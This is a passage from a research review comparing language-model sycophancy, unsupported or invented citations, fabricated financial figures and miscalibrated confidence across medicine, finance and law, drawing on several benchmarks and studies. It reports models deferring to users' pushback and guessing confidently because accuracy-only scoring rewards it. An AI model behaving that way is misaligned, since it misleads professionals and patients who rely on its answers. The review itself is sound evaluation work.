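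Sycophancy does not pass the ranking test on present evidence. Only Molfetta and colleagues ran the same models through matching tests in two of the three sectors, and the models' order in law was roughly the reverse of their order in medicine. The rank correlation between accuracy with altered legal documents and with altered medical ones is about −0.64. With seven models that could easily be chance, but it doesn't support a model-wide trait. Rankings also vary between tests within a sector. In finance, Zhao and colleagues found that OpenAI's models were best at resisting direct pushback and Anthropic's were best at resisting profiles.

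Some evidence suggests that training against sycophancy in one domain also reduces it in others. Anthropic built training scenarios from the ways people push back in conversations about relationships, and used them to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It then gave the new models the openings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7's rate of sycophancy on relationships was half that of Opus 4.6, and the rates for both new models fell across all topics of personal guidance. A shared cause would produce this pattern, but much else changes between models. Anthropic had no version trained without the scenarios for comparison, so it does not claim that they caused the improvement. A proper test would train two copies of one model, one with the scenarios and one without, and measure both on medical, financial and legal questions.

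Nobody has yet tested transfer across all three sectors, and the closest work is still Chen and colleagues' training on drug names. The filter that helped in finance has not been tested in medicine. Maximum reasoning is the most promising remedy, because it worked on puzzles that belong to no sector, and because a model that can check a diagnosis itself may well be able to check a balance sheet. For now, the type of task predicts whether a model will give way better than the sector does.

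## Unsupported claims in legal, medical and financial answers

Models also make unsupported claims to users who have expressed no opinion. The best-known cases are the invented citations that lawyers have filed in court. An unsupported claim can still be true. A model might give the right dose of a drug but attribute it to a guideline that never mentions the drug. A doctor who trusted the citation would know the right dose but be wrong about the evidence for it.

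### How HalluHard checks a citation

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed comparison of unsupported claims in law and medicine. Their HalluHard benchmark covers legal cases, medical guidelines, research questions and coding. They tested 17 configurations, each a model with particular settings, such as web search or extended reasoning.

Each conversation starts from a seed question. Of the 250 legal questions, 200 come from an earlier study of legal research tools, and a language model wrote the other 50 to resemble past California bar exam questions. For the 250 medical questions, the researchers collected published guidelines, such as those from Britain's NICE, and had GPT-5-mini turn them into open-ended exam questions. One is about the role of protein kinase inhibitors in treating cancer.

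The model under test answers the seed question. A second language model, playing the user, reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim. In the legal version, the instruction is to give pinpoint citations, which identify the page or paragraph as well as the case.

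An automated judge built on GPT-5-mini then checks the answers:

1. It extracts individual claims that come with a citation. The researchers sample five from each answer.
2. It searches the web for the cited source, in up to five rounds, and stops when it has enough evidence.
3. It opens the full text, including PDFs, and selects the passages closest to the claim, up to about 1,500 words. (An earlier judge, SAFE, used only the snippets that a search engine returns.)
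4. It decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the whole claim. If either answer is no, the claim counts as unsupported.

Fan and colleagues used 100 seed questions each for law and medicine. With three answers per question and five sampled claims per answer, a configuration could produce at most 1,500 claims in either subject. Claude Opus 4.5 without web search, for example, produced 1,454 legal claims, of which 44.8%, or about 650, failed. Its medical failure rate was 85.6%. On average, about two of the five claims sampled from a legal answer failed, compared with about four of the five from a medical answer.

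This does not show that Opus 4.5 is twice as unreliable in medicine, because the medical questions ask for detailed guideline content, whereas many of the legal ones pose a short hypothetical case. The judge also makes mistakes. A human who reviewed 100 of its legal verdicts agreed with 94% of those on whether the source existed and 86% of those on whether it supported the claim. Fan and colleagues report a similar check for research questions but none for medicine.

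### Missing sources and real sources that don't support the claim

A citation can fail because the source does not exist, or because the source is real but does not support the claim. The second failure is harder to catch, since looking the source up confirms that it exists. In one example from Fan and colleagues, a model cites SimpleQA, a real dataset of factual questions, to support the claim that the dataset's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. But the SimpleQA paper requires answers that do not change over time.

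Some sources counted as missing are real, because the judge rejects a citation if any detail is wrong. It rejected a real physics paper because the model gave the pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645. It also rejected a correctly cited federal appeals case because it could not confirm the volume and page numbers online.

Fan and colleagues report separate rates for the two failures only on research questions. The last column below is the total minus the rate for missing or miscited sources.

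| Configuration | All unsupported claims | Source missing or miscited | Real source, claim not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 75.3% | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 52.6% | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 29.6% | 7.0% | 22.6% |

The researchers conclude that failures of support are far more common than missing sources in every subject. Their figures probably overstate the difference, because the judge is instructed to mark a claim with a missing source as failing on support too. When these claims are subtracted from the failures of support, the two problems are almost equally common in Opus 4.5 without web search.

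Web search eliminated most of the nonexistent sources that both models cited, but GPT-5.2-thinking still cited real sources that didn't support its claims about as often as before. Some claims that once had an invented source may now have a real one that doesn't support them. Fan and colleagues point out that models cannot directly open the PDFs in their search results, and that GPT cites research papers more often while Claude cites more encyclopaedic pages. A model that finds a paper but cannot read it may guess at its contents.

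### Ranking the models in law and medicine

HalluHard allows a much better ranking test than the sycophancy studies did, because it used the same procedure for all 17 configurations in law and medicine. In this table, rank 1 means the lowest rate of unsupported claims.

| Configuration | Legal rate | Legal rank | Medical rate | Medical rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33.0% | 1 | 29.2% | 1 |
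| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 2 | 74.0% | 4 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 35.6% | 3 | 48.8% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 4 | 85.6% | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 5 | 85.9% | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4% | 6 | 72.7% | 3 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 46.9% | 7 | 83.8% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.8% | 8 | 86.1% | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 9 | 89.0% | 10.5 |
| GPT-5 | 52.8% | 10 | 92.8% | 14 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7% | 11 | 88.1% | 9 |
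| DeepSeek-Chat | 56.4% | 12 | 89.0% | 10.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 63.5% | 13 | 92.7% | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.1% | 14 | 95.7% | 17 |
| GLM-4.7-thinking | 67.7% | 15 | 90.9% | 12 |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | 70.0% | 16 | 95.0% | 15 |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 17 | 95.3% | 16 |

The law and medicine rankings have a Spearman correlation of about 0.91, or 0.88 without the two web-search configurations. Spearman's correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a configuration's two ranks and n is the number of configurations. GPT-5 has the largest d², 16, because it is 10th in law and 14th in medicine. The d² values for all configurations add up to 70.5, so the correlation is 1 − 423/4,896.

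The 17 configurations are not 17 independent cases, since seven come from OpenAI and four from Anthropic, and models from one developer share much of their training. But the agreement does not depend on counting the same families repeatedly. Taking only each developer's strongest reasoning configuration without web search leaves six: GPT-5.2-thinking, Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-Reasoner, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2. They come in exactly that order in both law and medicine, which would happen by chance one time in 720 if the two rankings were unrelated. (The match is not perfect for every choice of model. Plain GPT-5.2 would still come first in medicine, but only third in law.)

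General capability is a more serious rival explanation. Legal and coding ranks correlate at 0.89, almost as strongly as legal and medical ranks, even though the coding failures are quite different. They include commands to install nonexistent packages and calls to nonexistent functions.

Medical and coding ranks correlate at 0.79. Controlling for the coding rate, as a rough measure of capability, lowers the correlation between legal and medical ranks from 0.91 to about 0.75. Legal and medical results therefore seem to have something in common beyond what the coding rate measures. It could be a tendency to overstate what sources contain, or it could be an effect of the test, because the judge checked legal and medical answers claim by claim but coding answers as a whole. Some of the remaining 0.75 may still reflect capability, since the coding rate measures it only roughly.

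*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, provides some evidence against the capability explanation. The researchers asked 36 models 6,000 short factual questions, gave them no tools, and told them to admit when they did not know. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer does not lower it. General capability predicted this score poorly. For example, Llama 3.1 405B beat several newer models that are better at most other tasks.

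The best model also varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. These differences are compatible with HalluHard's 0.91, because the leader can change while most of the ranking stays the same, but they mean a hospital should not choose a model by its legal score.

In AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues calculate the "hallucination rate" by dividing wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct. HalluHard defines the term differently. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions (81% of the remaining 61%).

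### Web search and reasoning as remedies

HalluHard also allows a transfer test between law and medicine. Fan and colleagues tried two remedies in both subjects, and neither carried over consistently.

| Change | Legal cases | Medical guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Web search added to Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% → 33.0% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Web search added to GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% → 35.6% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
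| Reasoning added to GPT-5.2 | 46.4% → 33.5% | 72.7% → 74.0% |
| Reasoning added to GPT-5 | 52.8% → 46.9% | 92.8% → 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner instead of DeepSeek-Chat | 56.4% → 55.7% | 89.0% → 88.1% |

Web search removed about two thirds of Opus 4.5's unsupported medical claims but only about a quarter of its unsupported legal claims. It removed a third of GPT-5.2-thinking's unsupported medical claims and none of its legal ones. GPT-5.2-thinking's rate of unsupported legal claims rose from 33.5% to 35.6% with web search, but this increase could be due to chance. With about 1,500 claims in each run, the difference has a standard error of at least 1.7 percentage points, and more if errors cluster within conversations.

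One possible reason is that search engines find medical guidelines easily. Health bodies publish them for free, and one document often contains the whole answer. A bar-exam question does not name the case that settles it, so the model must find the case and then cite the right page of a long judgment. Fan and colleagues did not test this explanation. Search had a different effect in coding, where it cut GPT-5.2-thinking's rate from 32.2% to 15.8%, while Opus 4.5's rose slightly, from 25.7% to 29.0%.

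In GPT-5.2, reasoning helped in law but not in medicine, the opposite of web search. This matters because maximum reasoning looked like the most promising remedy for sycophancy. More reasoning can help a model solve a logic puzzle because the puzzle contains all the information needed, but it can't supply details of a medical guideline that the model doesn't recall.

Even in law, more reasoning did not help every model. GPT-5.2's rate of unsupported legal claims was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level. Both models cited more distinct sources as effort increased. Fan and colleagues suggest longer and more detailed answers give a model more chances to make mistakes.

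These uneven results could still have a shared cause. Search and reasoning may both affect the same tendency to fill gaps, and the outcome may depend on whether the missing fact is easy to find or possible to work out. But a company that has measured how much web search helps its medical product cannot assume that its legal product will improve as much.

### Obscure facts and repeated mistakes

Fan and colleagues also tested whether the subject matters when the type of fact is held constant. They wrote 350 short questions about arts, geography, history, research and science. In arts and research, half of the questions were about real but little-known items, such as works shown in local galleries or papers with fewer than 50 citations. The other half were about works and papers the researchers had made up. Both halves used the same templates, such as asking who wrote a given paper or what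 year an artist made a given work.

The models declined to answer more often about made-up items and gave more wrong answers about obscure real ones. This held in both arts and research, and the subject seemed to make little difference. The researchers suggest that a model's training data contains nothing about a made-up paper but just enough about an obscure one for a guess to have some chance of being right.

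Differences within coding fit this explanation. Most models had their lowest rates in Python, which is extremely common online. DeepSeek-Chat's rate was 48.7% in Python but 82.7% in Elixir, a much less common language. Gemini 3 Pro's rates were 21.3% and 42.0%, respectively.

If unsupported claims depend on how obscure a question is, much as sycophancy depends on how hard an answer is to check, then both risks vary within a sector. Questions about a rule of evidence in every law textbook or the standard treatment for a common infection should be safe, while questions about a minor appeals decision or a footnote in a specialist guideline would be risky. However, none of the five subjects in the experiment was law, medicine or finance, and each group had only 50 questions.

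In HalluHard, error rates also rose over the three turns of each conversation in law, medicine and research. One reason is that models reuse mistakes from their earlier answers, which remain in the conversation. In research conversations, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of the 166 wrong references from its first answers. Error rates in coding fell, which Fan and colleagues attribute to conversations that begin with a broad request and narrow to a small fix.

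### Evidence from finance

HalluHard has no financial questions, but Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues (2026) applied one method to all three sectors in *AdversaRiskQA*. They gave six models 200 questions on health, 100 on finance and 100 on law. Each prompt began with a confident falsehood, such as "As we know, cash is the least liquid asset", followed by a related question. An AI judge decided whether a reader of the reply would realise that the opening statement was false. This partly tests deference, since the user supplies the falsehood, but a model that doesn't correct it leaves an unsupported claim in the conversation.

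The difficulty of the question mattered more than the sector. In finance, the models corrected on average 98.2% of basic falsehoods and 78.3% of advanced ones, while sector averages ranged only from about 83% in law to 88% in finance. In law, however, the models did worse on basic questions (77.6%) than on advanced ones (88.1%). Szelestey and colleagues suggest that popular legal myths in the training data may be to blame, which would mean that common falsehoods can be as hard to correct as little-known ones.

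These averages leave out every question on which any model produced an empty or garbled reply. On the remaining questions, the models' ranks correlate at 0.89 between health and both finance and law, and at 0.83 between finance and law. Qwen3-4B corrected more falsehoods in every sector than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 30 times its size, so capability does not obviously explain these correlations. But if failed replies count as errors, both correlations involving health drop to around zero, because some models failed far more often on health questions than others. With only six models, neither set of correlations is strong evidence.

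Szelestey and colleagues also used web searches to check the individual facts in longer answers by Qwen3-30B. When the prompt contained a falsehood, about 92% of the facts in the model's replies were correct in health, 93% in finance and 89% in law. HalluHard's failure rates are far higher, partly because a statement in that test must match the source the model cites, whereas in Szelestey's it only has to be true. Szelestey's questions were probably easier as well.

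Training a model for finance can greatly increase the number of figures it invents. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, started with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of financial writing. They then trained that version further on financial questions and arithmetic, which was meant to make it better with numbers. All three versions summarised 240 financial texts. The original model invented a sum of money in 5.4% of its summaries, the version trained on financial writing did so in 82.5%, and the version with extra arithmetic training in 90.8%. (The paper's abstract gives the last figure as 98%, but its results table has 90.8%.)

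The amount of training does not explain the increase. When Li and Liu trained a model on 3,500 examples of financial writing and no arithmetic, the rate was 64.6%, though it would probably have been higher if the model had not sometimes got stuck repeating a sentence. The results were worst for texts that contained no sums of money. The original model invented a sum in 0.8% of summaries of these texts, and the fine-tuned models did so in 90–100%. Some figures, such as "USD 3.3 billion", appeared repeatedly in summaries of unrelated texts.

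The cause of the invented figures may not be specific to finance. The training examples seem to have taught the model that a financial summary contains sums of money, so it supplied them even when the source text had none. Fine-tuning on legal memos full of citations might lead a model to invent citations in the same way, but Li and Liu did not test other sectors. Training for a sector does not always do harm, either. Google's medical version of Gemma changed its diagnosis under pressure less often than the original model.

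The rates in this study are not directly comparable with HalluHard's. Li and Liu counted summaries with at least one invented sum, while HalluHard counts individual claims. If each claim failed independently at GPT-5.2-thinking's legal rate of 33.5%, the chance of at least one failure among five claims would be 1 − 0.665⁵, or about 87%. So 33.5% per claim and 82.5% per summary could describe similarly unreliable writing. The tasks also differ, because Mistral was given the source text and most of HalluHard's configurations had to rely on memory.

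Financial agents can also make errors in tool calls, the instructions they send to other software. Noël (2026), in *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, counted tool calls that looked valid but contained an error, such as a made-up function name or a wrong value. Llama 3.1 8B made such errors in 61.3% of 1,000 financial tasks, 2.8 times its rate of 21.7% on 1,000 general tasks. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 3.5 times, but that is the ratio of Llama's financial rate to that of a second model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B.) Qwen's error rate was slightly lower on financial tasks (17.4%) than on general ones (20.0%).

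Task difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain why Llama did worse on financial tasks, since Qwen did not. The cause may be how Llama handles these particular tools, but two small models are not enough to tell. Noël counts made-up functions and wrong values in the same total, although a made-up function is fairly similar to a made-up source and a wrong value is often just a slip.

### Newer models

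Newer models have superseded all those tested in HalluHard, and its rates are probably too high for current models. The highest score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard was 4.8 in November 2025, for Claude 4.1 Opus. In September 2026 it was 44, for GPT-6 Astra, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. These are overall scores, so they don't show whether models improved equally in law, health and business.

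Most of the improvement seems to come from greater knowledge. Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, up from 36% for Claude 4.1 Opus. Since the score is correct answers minus wrong ones, Fable 5.1 must have answered about 24% wrongly, compared with about 31% for the older model. But when Fable 5.1 did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with about 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus. The questions Fable 5.1 still misses may be ones where a gap in its knowledge is especially hard to recognise. A model can also have a low rate on this measure without being useful. The very small MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, 1%, presumably because it declines to answer most questions.

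## Miscalibrated confidence and error detectors

A wrong answer does less harm when it comes with a warning. A lawyer who sees that a model gives a citation a 40% chance of being right will look it up, but may not if the model gives it 95%. Stated confidence could protect users against both deference and unsupported claims, but only if answers given with 95% confidence are right about equally often in medicine, finance and law.

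### Measuring confidence

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, and N is the total number. The table shows the calculation for ten invented answers.

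| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 40% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.06 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.16. Overconfidence is a simpler measure: average confidence minus overall accuracy, here 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. It is smaller than the ECE because the model's underconfidence in the last group partly cancels its overconfidence in the others.

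AUROC, the same AUC used for the sycophancy probes, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which neither earlier number shows. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 11 pairs and ties in eight, which count half, so the AUROC is 15/24, or 0.625.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the model in the table had given all ten answers 60% confidence, its ECE would be zero but its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than guessing. If it had halved every confidence, its ECE would rise to 0.24 but its AUROC would stay at 0.625.

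### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a reason to expect the same confidence problem in every sector. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Guessing has the higher average score whenever the chance of being right is above zero, whatever the subject.

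The researchers examined ten widely used tests, covering science, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though its grading scale may still rank an admission of ignorance below an answer with errors. Developers use scores like these to choose between versions of a model, and the same chosen version goes to hospitals, banks and law firms.

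*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, tests a simple safeguard on four models using 4,326 factual questions from SimpleQA. The model answers each question twice and declines if its two answers disagree. With the safeguard, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, but its correct answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models.

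The proposed fix is to penalise wrong answers and tell the model the penalty. If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p is above L / (1 + L). The penalty should therefore be t / (1 − t) if the model is to answer only when its confidence is above t. This gives a penalty of 3 for a 75% threshold and 9 for a 90% threshold. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula and the 2026 version both give 3.) When the questions stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard improved all four models' scores.

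However, the models still guessed too often when told the penalty. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. Training may have made guessing a habit that instructions reduce but do not eliminate, or the models may have overestimated their chances of being right. Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model, still usually guessed on AA-Omniscience when it did not have the right answer.

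The argument explains why models answer when they should decline. It does less to explain why they overstate their confidence, because accuracy scoring ignores confidence. "12 March, though I'm only 20% sure" gets the same score as "12 March". Preference training may explain the overconfidence, if raters favour replies that sound sure. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning. Either accuracy scoring or preference training could explain that change. In both accounts, the damage occurs during general post-training, before any product for a particular sector exists.

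In the theory, pre-training also causes errors, and their rate can depend on the subject. Kalai and colleagues prove that for facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people, a calibrated model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A sector with many such one-off facts would then produce more errors than one whose facts are repeated in many documents, even with identical training. This fits the finding that models do worse on obscure facts. It fits invented citations less well, because models make up references to books and articles even though these usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles.

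### Hard questions and easy ones

Sectors may also seem to differ in calibration because their test questions differ in difficulty. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models put 88% confidence in answers that were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well, and overconfident on logic problems from the US law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6%. (Those problems test reasoning and need no legal knowledge.)

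These sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached, and the model guesses their age at death. It then states the probability that its guess is within one, five, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the real probability. For the one-year range, the models stated 34.2% on average, but the real figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5%, but the real figure was 92.0%.

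Psychologists have long called this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is statistical. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and changes less than accuracy does, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

As the best achievable accuracy fell, overconfidence grew much more slowly in reasoning models than in chat models. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls in step with accuracy, and a slope of 1 means that confidence does not change with difficulty. The average slope was 0.73 for the six chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996 and stated about 80% confidence on average, while DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053. The reasoning models also had a far lower expected calibration error (0.037 against 0.150).

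Questions can be much harder in one sector than in another. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, collected answers from six open reasoning models to medical, financial, legal and other questions. Of the Qwen3-14B answers they kept for training, 83% were correct on the medical set, 66% on the financial set and 46% on the legal set.

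A rough calculation from those figures shows that the hard-easy effect alone could make the same pattern of stated confidence test differently in each field. A straight line through the two LifeEval averages gives a stated confidence of about 29 + 0.56 × accuracy, in percentage points. On that line, a model with Qwen3-14B's accuracy would state about 75% confidence in medicine, 66% in finance and 55% in law. It would be 8 points underconfident in medicine, about right in finance and 9 points overconfident in law.

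But the same line predicts about 73% confidence for answers that are right 79% of the time, while Michael and colleagues' models averaged 88%. Something besides difficulty, perhaps the form of the question, also affects a model's stated confidence. To separate the effects of sector and difficulty, researchers would have to compare medical, financial and legal questions that a model gets right equally often.

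### Estimating confidence in medicine, finance and law

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested whether a separate program could predict if a model's answers were right better than the model itself could. They trained more than ten kinds of estimator on answers to 10,000 questions, with 1,000 each from a medical, a financial and a legal set and the rest from mathematics and general reasoning. Some estimators used the model's written reasoning to predict whether the final answer was right, and others used its internal activity. The researchers then tested the estimators on different sets of questions from the same broad fields.

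| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own stated confidence | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| Best at separating right from wrong (reads the reasoning as plain text) | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| Best calibrated (also uses the structure of the reasoning steps) | 0.670 | 0.148 |

Stated confidence had the worst ECE and flagged only about 14% of wrong answers as likely to be wrong. The reasoning models did much better on LifeEval. The models tested here were smaller, with 4 to 33 billion parameters, and an exam question gives fewer clues to its difficulty than a LifeEval range of one year or 20 years does.

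The researchers describe a persistent trade-off between AUROC and ECE, but their figures show very little trade-off among the top methods, since the best-calibrated one is only 0.002 behind the leader on AUROC. The low AUROC of even the best estimator matters more, because it means that the estimator ranks a right answer below a wrong one about a third of the time.

Nearly every method was badly miscalibrated on the medical test set, MedMCQA, where accuracy hardly rose with estimated confidence. Calibration on the financial set was moderate. The estimators were trained on medical questions from a different collection, MedQA, so confidence estimates may not carry over even within medicine.

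### Overconfidence after medical training

Training a model for a sector can worsen its calibration. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four small models on 1,179 questions about medical images. LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 44.3%, compared with 32.7% and 27.7% for two general models. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on medical data may damage calibration. However, the fourth model, MedVLM-R1, is also medical and had the lowest ECE, 25.6%. It was trained with reinforcement learning, but the four models differ in too many other ways to attribute its lower ECE to the training method. None of the models was much good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, with AUROCs from 0.49 to 0.56.

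*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by testing the general Llama-3.1-8B against UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text. The models had to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options and, in a second task, decide whether a word in a patient's record was jargon. The general model scored slightly higher on definitions (76.1% against 74.1%) and clearly higher on spotting jargon (58.8% against 53.1%). UltraMedical was more overconfident on both tasks.

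In 368 cases, UltraMedical misclassified a word that the general model classified correctly, and in 367 of them it labeled an ordinary word as jargon. Measured by the gap between the scores for the two options, UltraMedical was also about twice as decisive in these cases as the general model was in the cases where only the general model was wrong.

This resembles the sums of money that Mistral-7B invented after financial fine-tuning. In both cases, the model seems to have learned what text in its sector usually contains and then reported it whether or not it was there. If so, narrow fine-tuning could be a shared cause, even though it happens separately in each sector. Two small models are weak evidence for this, and neither medical study measured the tuned models' confidence in finance or law.

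### Do corrections carry over?

Developers can correct a model's confidence without retraining it. One method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of every stated probability by a number T. With T = 2, a confidence of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1), 10% becomes 25%, and 50% stays the same. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, so it can also raise or lower every probability. Such corrections can bring stated confidence closer to actual accuracy, but if they keep the answers in the same order of confidence, they leave AUROC unchanged and the model no better at telling good answers from bad.

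In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether a correction fitted in one subject works in another. They used 13 AI judges, models that state the probability that another model's answer is right, and eight kinds of task, including mathematics, reading, summarising and coding. None of the tasks was medical, financial or legal. For each judge, they fitted a correction on one task and applied it to another, making 1,176 transfers. The table covers the main group of 448 transfers, which used eight small judges. It shows Brier scores (average squared error), where lower is better.

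| Correction | Fitted on | Change in Brier score | Transfers that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt | One other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature | One other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature | All the other tasks together | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt | 16 answers from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature | 16 answers from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Temperature scaling seems to carry over well, but this may show only that the judges deserve little trust, rather than that they were overconfident in much the same way everywhere. The temperature fitted on all the other tasks lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.251. Always assigning a probability of 50% scores exactly 0.25, so the researchers would have done about as well by ignoring the judges.

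Platt scaling did harm more often, probably because the number it adds reflects how often answers were right in the original task. A correction learned on a task where most answers were wrong will lower confidence on a task where most are right. In a fifth of the fits, the correction gave every answer practically the same probability regardless of the judge's score, which Afrin and Shihab attribute to tasks with extremely high or low accuracy.

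Platt corrections fitted on another task could do more harm to better judges. Among four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, these corrections did harm in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier judge, they worsened the Brier score from 0.232 to 0.284 on average, while Platt corrections fitted on 16 answers from the new task improved it to 0.180. A score of 0.180 is well below 0.25, the score for always giving 50% confidence, so in this case the correction kept useful information.

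The audit also provides weak evidence that difficulty doesn't explain the differences between subjects. If it did, a correction should fail most when accuracy in the two tasks is furthest apart. But the correlation between the accuracy gap and the harm was only 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. The evidence is weak because each task had only 40 questions, and Afrin and Shihab estimated each accuracy from 16 of them. At an accuracy of 50%, such an estimate has a standard error of 12.5 points.

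They also prove that the accuracy gap between two tasks cannot show whether a judge's calibration carries over from one to the other. For example, a judge might rate half the answers 25% likely to be correct and the other half 75%. In one task those figures are exactly right, while in another they are reversed, so that the answers rated 25% are correct 75% of the time and vice versa. Accuracy is 50% in both tasks, so the accuracy gap is zero, but the judge's calibration is perfect in the first and terrible in the second.

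### The hallucination-neuron study

A detector that reads a model's internal activity might avoid these problems, if that activity shows a recognisable pattern whenever the model makes things up. Gao and colleagues reported in 2025 that a set of neurons making up less than 0.1% of those in a model's feed-forward layers predicts when the model will give a false answer. They found these "H-neurons" (H for hallucination) using TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and checked them on similar tests.

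In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested whether the neurons that predict errors in one subject also predict them in others. They used five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of six subjects: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and finding security flaws in code. For every answer, they recorded how strongly each neuron fired, multiplied by the size of its connection to the rest of the model. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from these numbers whether the answer was wrong. The training penalises the classifier for every neuron it uses, so it relies on a small number, often around a hundred.

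For each model, they trained one classifier per subject and tested it on all six subjects. These are the AUROCs averaged over the five models, with tests on the classifier's own subject in bold.

| Trained on | General | Law | Finance | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Law | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
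| Finance | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

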